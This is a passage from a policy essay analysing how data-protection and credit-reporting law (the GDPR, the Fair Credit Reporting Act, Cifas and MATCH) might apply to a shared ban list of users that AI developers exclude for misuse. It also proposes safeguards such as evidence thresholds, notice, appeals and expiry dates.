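Automatic refusals may also fall under the GDPR's restrictions on decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, but this is unsettled. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A ban-list match could count as one too if developers nearly always followed it. But a court would first have to decide whether losing access to an AI model affects someone as seriously as losing credit. A penetration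 tester who can't work without the model would have a stronger case than a hobbyist. The UK relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions in 2025 but kept the right to ask for human intervention in significant ones.

### The US Fair Credit Reporting Act

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The closest law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that regularly assemble information about individuals for others to use in decisions on credit, insurance, jobs and certain other transactions. If the Act applied to a shared ban list, the list's operator would need reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy and would usually have to investigate disputes within 30 days. Most negative entries would expire after seven years. A developer that refused someone because of a report from the list would have to tell that person and identify the operator.

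The best argument that the Act would cover a shared ban list for AI developers comes from a similar list of drivers. Uber and Lyft announced in March 2021 that they would share information on drivers they had removed over sexual assaults and other serious incidents. They gave the job to HireRight, a background-check company. Top Class Actions calls HireRight a consumer reporting agency, which is the Act's term for such a business. Fortune (2021) reported that using a third party was meant to address legal concerns about competitors sharing the data. A central body that pooled bans from AI developers would do similar work.

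But drivers are looking for work, which the Act expressly mentions, while an applicant to Daybreak wants a tool. The Act also covers some business transactions that an individual starts, but courts could limit this to personal purchases, and most vetted users want access for their jobs. The Act excludes a company's report of its own dealings with someone, so a direct warning from Anthropic to OpenAI would probably fall outside it, while a central list would be more likely to fall inside. Companies on the list wouldn't count as consumers.

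Even where the Act applies, a mistaken listing isn't always enough for a lawsuit. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit agency had told a car dealer that a customer might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, because it compared only first and last names. The case covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. The Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to another business could sue over the inaccuracy. A researcher wrongly placed on a ban list that nobody had consulted might likewise have to wait for a refusal before suing.

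### Which safeguards would work

A strict evidence threshold would have kept OpenAI's August removals off the list, because a verification fault isn't evidence that anyone misused a model. It also gives later reviewers evidence to check. In the mortgage case that the Ombudsman used to explain Cifas' rules, Halifax could show that someone had altered tax documents, and the marker stayed. However, a strict threshold would also keep some real attackers off the list. It also works only if people apply it correctly, as the case of the merchant with too few chargebacks shows.

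Narrow categories would mean fewer borderline judgments. HireRight's *What is the Industry Sharing Safety Program?* describes a drivers' list limited to the most serious safety incidents, and Uber requires participants to classify reports in the same way. AI developers could start with confirmed break-ins, extortion and serious biological threats. Failed verification, an ineligible region, public criticism and compliance with a government order would not be grounds for listing.

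Developers could still share weaker suspicions if they kept them separate. Cifas also sends members intelligence reports, which it normally deletes within 18 months. Members may investigate the information but must not use it as the reason to refuse someone a product or job. The same rule would be sensible for suspicious prompts, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a reviewer had rejected someone because of one.

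People who aren't notified of an entry may not discover it for years. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3619227* describes a woman whom Halifax listed in 2017 and who found out in 2022, after applying for a credit card. Halifax had no duty to tell the man in the mortgage case either, since its terms had already warned him that it might share information. A similar line in a developer's terms wouldn't tell someone that an entry existed or what she was accused of. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5623832*, a customer said she couldn't offer evidence against her marker because she didn't know the reasons for it.

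An appeal helps only if the person hearing it can change the result. Mastercard normally removes an entry early only if the company that made it admits a mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has since met the standard. Acquirers must answer removal requests within 30 days, but they may refuse. Cifas offers an independent review after the filing company's final response. The Ombudsman can also order a bank to act, and in *DRN-5946650* it made Santander remove a marker and pay £200. The payment was small for someone whose remortgage ran into difficulty, but removing the marker was probably worth much more.

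AI developers would need a similar outside reviewer, with access to the conversations behind a ban and the power to delete the entry. Under *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, an official exchange might have to offer a hearing. The Ombudsman's guidance for businesses gives firms 15 working days to answer a complaint about a fraud marker, or 35 days if they need longer. An independent tester could lose several contracts in that time, so developers should at least stop relying on a disputed entry during the review, unless they have confirmed the misuse.

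Expiry dates on ban-list entries limit the harm from mistakes that nobody finds. Five or six years is a very long time in this field, where the first of the current vetting programs began only in February 2026. Developers could delete probable cases after one year and confirmed cases after three, unless new evidence appeared. An attacker could wait that long but would still have to pass ordinary vetting to return.

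Corrections have to reach everyone who received the entry. Credit agencies such as TransUnion also hold Cifas data, so deleting the original may not be enough. Under private matching, the developer that withdraws a ban may not know whom to tell. An exchange could alert members when a developer withdraws a ban, and require them to reopen any refusal that relied on that ban. MATCH can send a similar alert to an acquirer that searched for a merchant and found nothing, if someone lists that merchant within the next year.

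Independent decisions are the most effective way to keep one mistaken entry from excluding someone from every developer. But a developer can promise to judge each case itself and still refuse almost everyone who matches an entry on the list. An outside auditor could detect this by comparing how often each member refuses people after a match with how often those people later prove the entry wrong. The auditor should also check a random sample of entries, including ones nobody has appealed. Britain's system of fraud markers has a gap in oversight because the Ombudsman can examine the bank that filed a marker but not the fraud agency that holds it.

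### Whether notice helps attackers

Developers could object that notice warns attackers to change their identifiers and destroy evidence, but this objection is weak for most bans because users already know that their account has stopped working. A criminal can buy a new phone number the same afternoon without being told about the list. An honest user may assume that the problem is limited to one company and not realize why the next one refuses her.

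The details of a notice can still be dangerous, for instance if they reveal which shared payment card linked a group of accounts. A developer can address this with partial notice, which gives the category, date and conduct and explains how to appeal, without revealing how the developer detected the misuse. An attacker learns nothing new about his own conduct from such a notice. The penetration tester in the earlier example, however, would learn that Anthropic thinks she entered a clinic's network without permission, and could then produce her client's letter.

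Delaying notice to a banned person makes sense while investigators are still watching accomplices' accounts or warning victims. Thirty days might be a reasonable limit, with an extension only if someone outside the team that imposed the ban agrees. Until the person is notified, other developers should treat her entry on the shared list only as a reason to check more carefully, because she can't contest an accusation she doesn't know about.

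Neither approach works if secrecy has to last indefinitely, as it might with a suspected plan to make a pathogen. Developers should take such a case to the police, who can investigate in ways a company can't. If developers also keep a secret entry on the ban list, the outside auditor should see the evidence and be able to delete the entry, since the person listed can't object.
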